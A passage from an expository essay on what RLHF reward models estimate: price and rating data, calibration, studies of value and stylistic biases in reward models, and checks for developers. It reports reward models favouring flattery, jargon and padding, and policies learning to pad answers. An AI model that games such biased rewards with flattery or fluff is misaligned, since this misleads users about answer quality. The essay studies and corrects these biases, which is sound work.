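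Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 such prices from five people, who said that this took about 6–10% longer than ordinary comparisons. A model trained on the prices predicted prices for new pairs with 56% lower squared error than a model trained with DPO on choices alone. Part of this advantage may come from DPO having no information about the scale of the prices. Also, nobody actually paid these prices. Whitfill and Slocum also suggest dividing each person's prices by their standard deviation, which removes the effect of differences in wealth but also removes any real difference in how much people care.

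Ratings of single responses give both a zero and a unit. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, describe reward models trained by regression to predict several ratings, such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. To combine the predicted ratings into one score, the researchers search for the weights that best order a set of preference pairs, so comparisons still determine how much each rating counts. Whitfill and Slocum object that the steps of a rating scale need not be equal. A five-star answer isn't necessarily five times as good as a one-star answer.

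*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts a probability for each possible rating instead of a single score, so its prediction can have two peaks when raters disagree about a response. Labels of "good", "normal" and "bad" tie parts of the scale to absolute quality. Adding these labels raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average on three benchmarks from 68.5 to 68.9. This small gain isn't evidence against the labels, because the benchmarks compare the scores of responses to the same prompt and can't test whether those scores are all too high or too low.

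A score meets the weaker requirement of *calibration* if, among all the cases where it predicts a 70% chance of an event, the event happens 70% of the time. A developer can check this on fresh judgements and correct the score with a logistic regression. For an approval classifier, the regression fits two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, so that the log-odds of approval are $\alpha+\gamma r$. For pairs, only $\gamma$ matters. If a gap of 2 predicts that raters will agree 88% of the time, but they agree 73% of the time, $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the gaps are twice as large as they should be.

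Calibration adds information about the average error, but as long as $\gamma$ is positive, it can't correct the order of two responses to the same prompt. A classifier that gives every response the base rate is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to choose between responses.

### What inspection studies find

Several recent studies look for values and biases in trained reward models. A bias could come from the raters' opinions, from what the negative examples happened to contain, or from the language model used to initialize the reward model.

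Christian and colleagues (2025) compared the ten reward models' rankings of Wikipedia topics with rankings from a website where visitors choose between topics. The average rank correlation between a model and the visitors was only 0.29. The topic "Black people" ranked about 200th among visitors but had an average rank of about 6,600th among the models. They suggest that training for harmlessness may be responsible. Such training could have this effect even if no rater disliked the topic. If rejected answers in the training data mention a group four times as often as chosen ones, because many of those mentions are hateful, a network that recognises the words but not the context would lower the score of any answer mentioning the group by log 4, or 1.39. The low ranking could also come from the base model, and the study can't separate these causes.

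Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the base model in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They trained reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using the same preference data and settings. The Llama version gave higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma version to words about relationships, such as "love". The raters and rejected responses can't explain this difference because they were the same for both models.

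The language models themselves had the same tendencies. The log ratio of Llama's probabilities to Gemma's can serve as a reward, because training Gemma on it would turn Gemma into Llama. Tokens that neither model would produce dominate the raw ratio, so Christian and colleagues weighted it by the average of the two probabilities. "Freedom" then scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models they tried.

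More preference data narrowed the gap between the two reward models, and about 100,000 pairs removed most of it. But reward models built on Qwen, a third model family, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. The test used one-word answers, which are probably rare in preference data, so the base model may matter less for ordinary responses. The experiment also explains only differences between reward models, so a bias that both share could still come from the raters or the negatives.

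Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, come closest to separating the effects of raters from the effects of data. They rewrote answers to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness while keeping the rest the same, then asked people and models to choose between the versions. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39% of cases. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for humans and +0.36 for a reward model.

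In 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data, when only one response used lists, raters chose it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one used jargon. Raters may have chosen responses with jargon more often without liking jargon itself, because better answers to technical questions may use more technical terms.

However, counting how often the jargon version wins exaggerates small biases. A 54.4% share corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.18, but a reward model that added exactly 0.18 for jargon would prefer the jargon version in every otherwise equal pair. The average reward gap would show whether the model relies on jargon more than its data justify.

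*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) finds that reward models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and can reward harmful stereotypes. The mismatch alone doesn't show whether the raters held those opinions. *SAFER* (2025) looks for safety-related features by comparing the network's internal activity on chosen and rejected responses. The features it finds therefore depend on the rejected responses, and a different set of rejected responses might yield different features.

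### Checks for practitioners

A developer can test the influence of the negatives by training a second reward model with different ones, keeping the positives, base model and settings fixed. Christian and colleagues ran the same kind of controlled comparison, but changed only the base model. The developer should compare how the two reward models rank the same fresh responses, ideally from the policy that the reward will train. Some disagreement is noise, so the developer also needs to measure that noise by retraining with the original negatives and a new random seed.

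A ranking that stays the same under one alternative set of negatives may still depend on the choice of negatives. In the running example, replacing the disapproved draws with the weak model's outputs leaves the order of *a*, *b* and *c* unchanged, but replacing them with the terse model's outputs puts *b* first.

If the positives and negatives come from different generators, a second check is to train a classifier to tell the generators apart, using outputs that nobody has judged or filtered. Otherwise it would partly learn the raters' preferences. The classifier's log-odds estimate the source term of the reward, the part unrelated to approval.

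High accuracy in this test is a warning, but it doesn't measure how much the reward is distorted. The best possible classifier can tell the pool from the weak model 75% of the time and from the terse model 70% of the time, yet the terse model distorts the reward far more. The developer therefore has to look at which responses the classifier favours, and can start simply by counting features in the chosen and rejected responses, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did.

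One repair is to add training pairs in which the version with more of a feature, such as lists or technical terms, is always the rejected one. This reduced the reward model's disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%, with little change in benchmark accuracy. Because the added pairs always count against the feature, the model can learn to penalize it even when people want it.

The third check is to recalibrate the reward on fresh judgements of the current policy's outputs, separately for each important kind of prompt. If the fitted slope $\gamma$ is well below 1, the gaps between rewards are too large and a larger $\beta$ would be safer. If $\gamma$ is near zero or negative for some kind of prompt, the reward's ranking is unreliable for those prompts and the developer needs new training data. For thumbs-up data, the fresh judgements should come from a random sample of users,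 because voluntary clicks would repeat the original bias.

### Whether the target matters if the policy is good

A developer might reply that none of this matters as long as the trained policy behaves well, and the work of Skalse and colleagues partly supports this. Different rewards often lead to the same best policy, as when they differ only by a prompt offset, and then there is no reason to find out which one is true. Ahrabian and colleagues are similarly practical about the base model, which they recommend treating as a setting to tune. They trained reward models from 40 language models and found benchmark gains of up to 14% over the usual choice at a similar size.

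But Skalse and colleagues also show that a reward can be good enough in one environment and useless in another. Suppose an action succeeds half the time, and all we can learn from the data is that its average reward is 5. A reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure fits the data, and so does the reverse. If the action succeeds 90% of the time in a new environment, its average reward is 9 under the first and 1 under the second. The theorem is about rewards that depend on an action's outcome, so it doesn't apply directly to a network that scores only text. Such a network can have a similar problem when the policy changes. For example, one that couldn't check facts learned to favour padding when it was trained on one pool but not when it was trained on another.

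Knowing what a reward model estimates also helps explain why a policy behaves badly. If a chatbot pads its answers, human evaluation will reveal the padding but not its cause. If raters like padding, the developer can change the raters' instructions. If the preferred and rejected answers came from different sources and the rejected ones were terse, new instructions won't help, because raters never compared the two sources. If the habit comes from the base model, more preference data may reduce it.

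When a team uses a reward model once, on a policy whose responses are close to the pool the model was trained on, and people judge the result, the policy's behaviour seems to me to be better evidence than the reward score.
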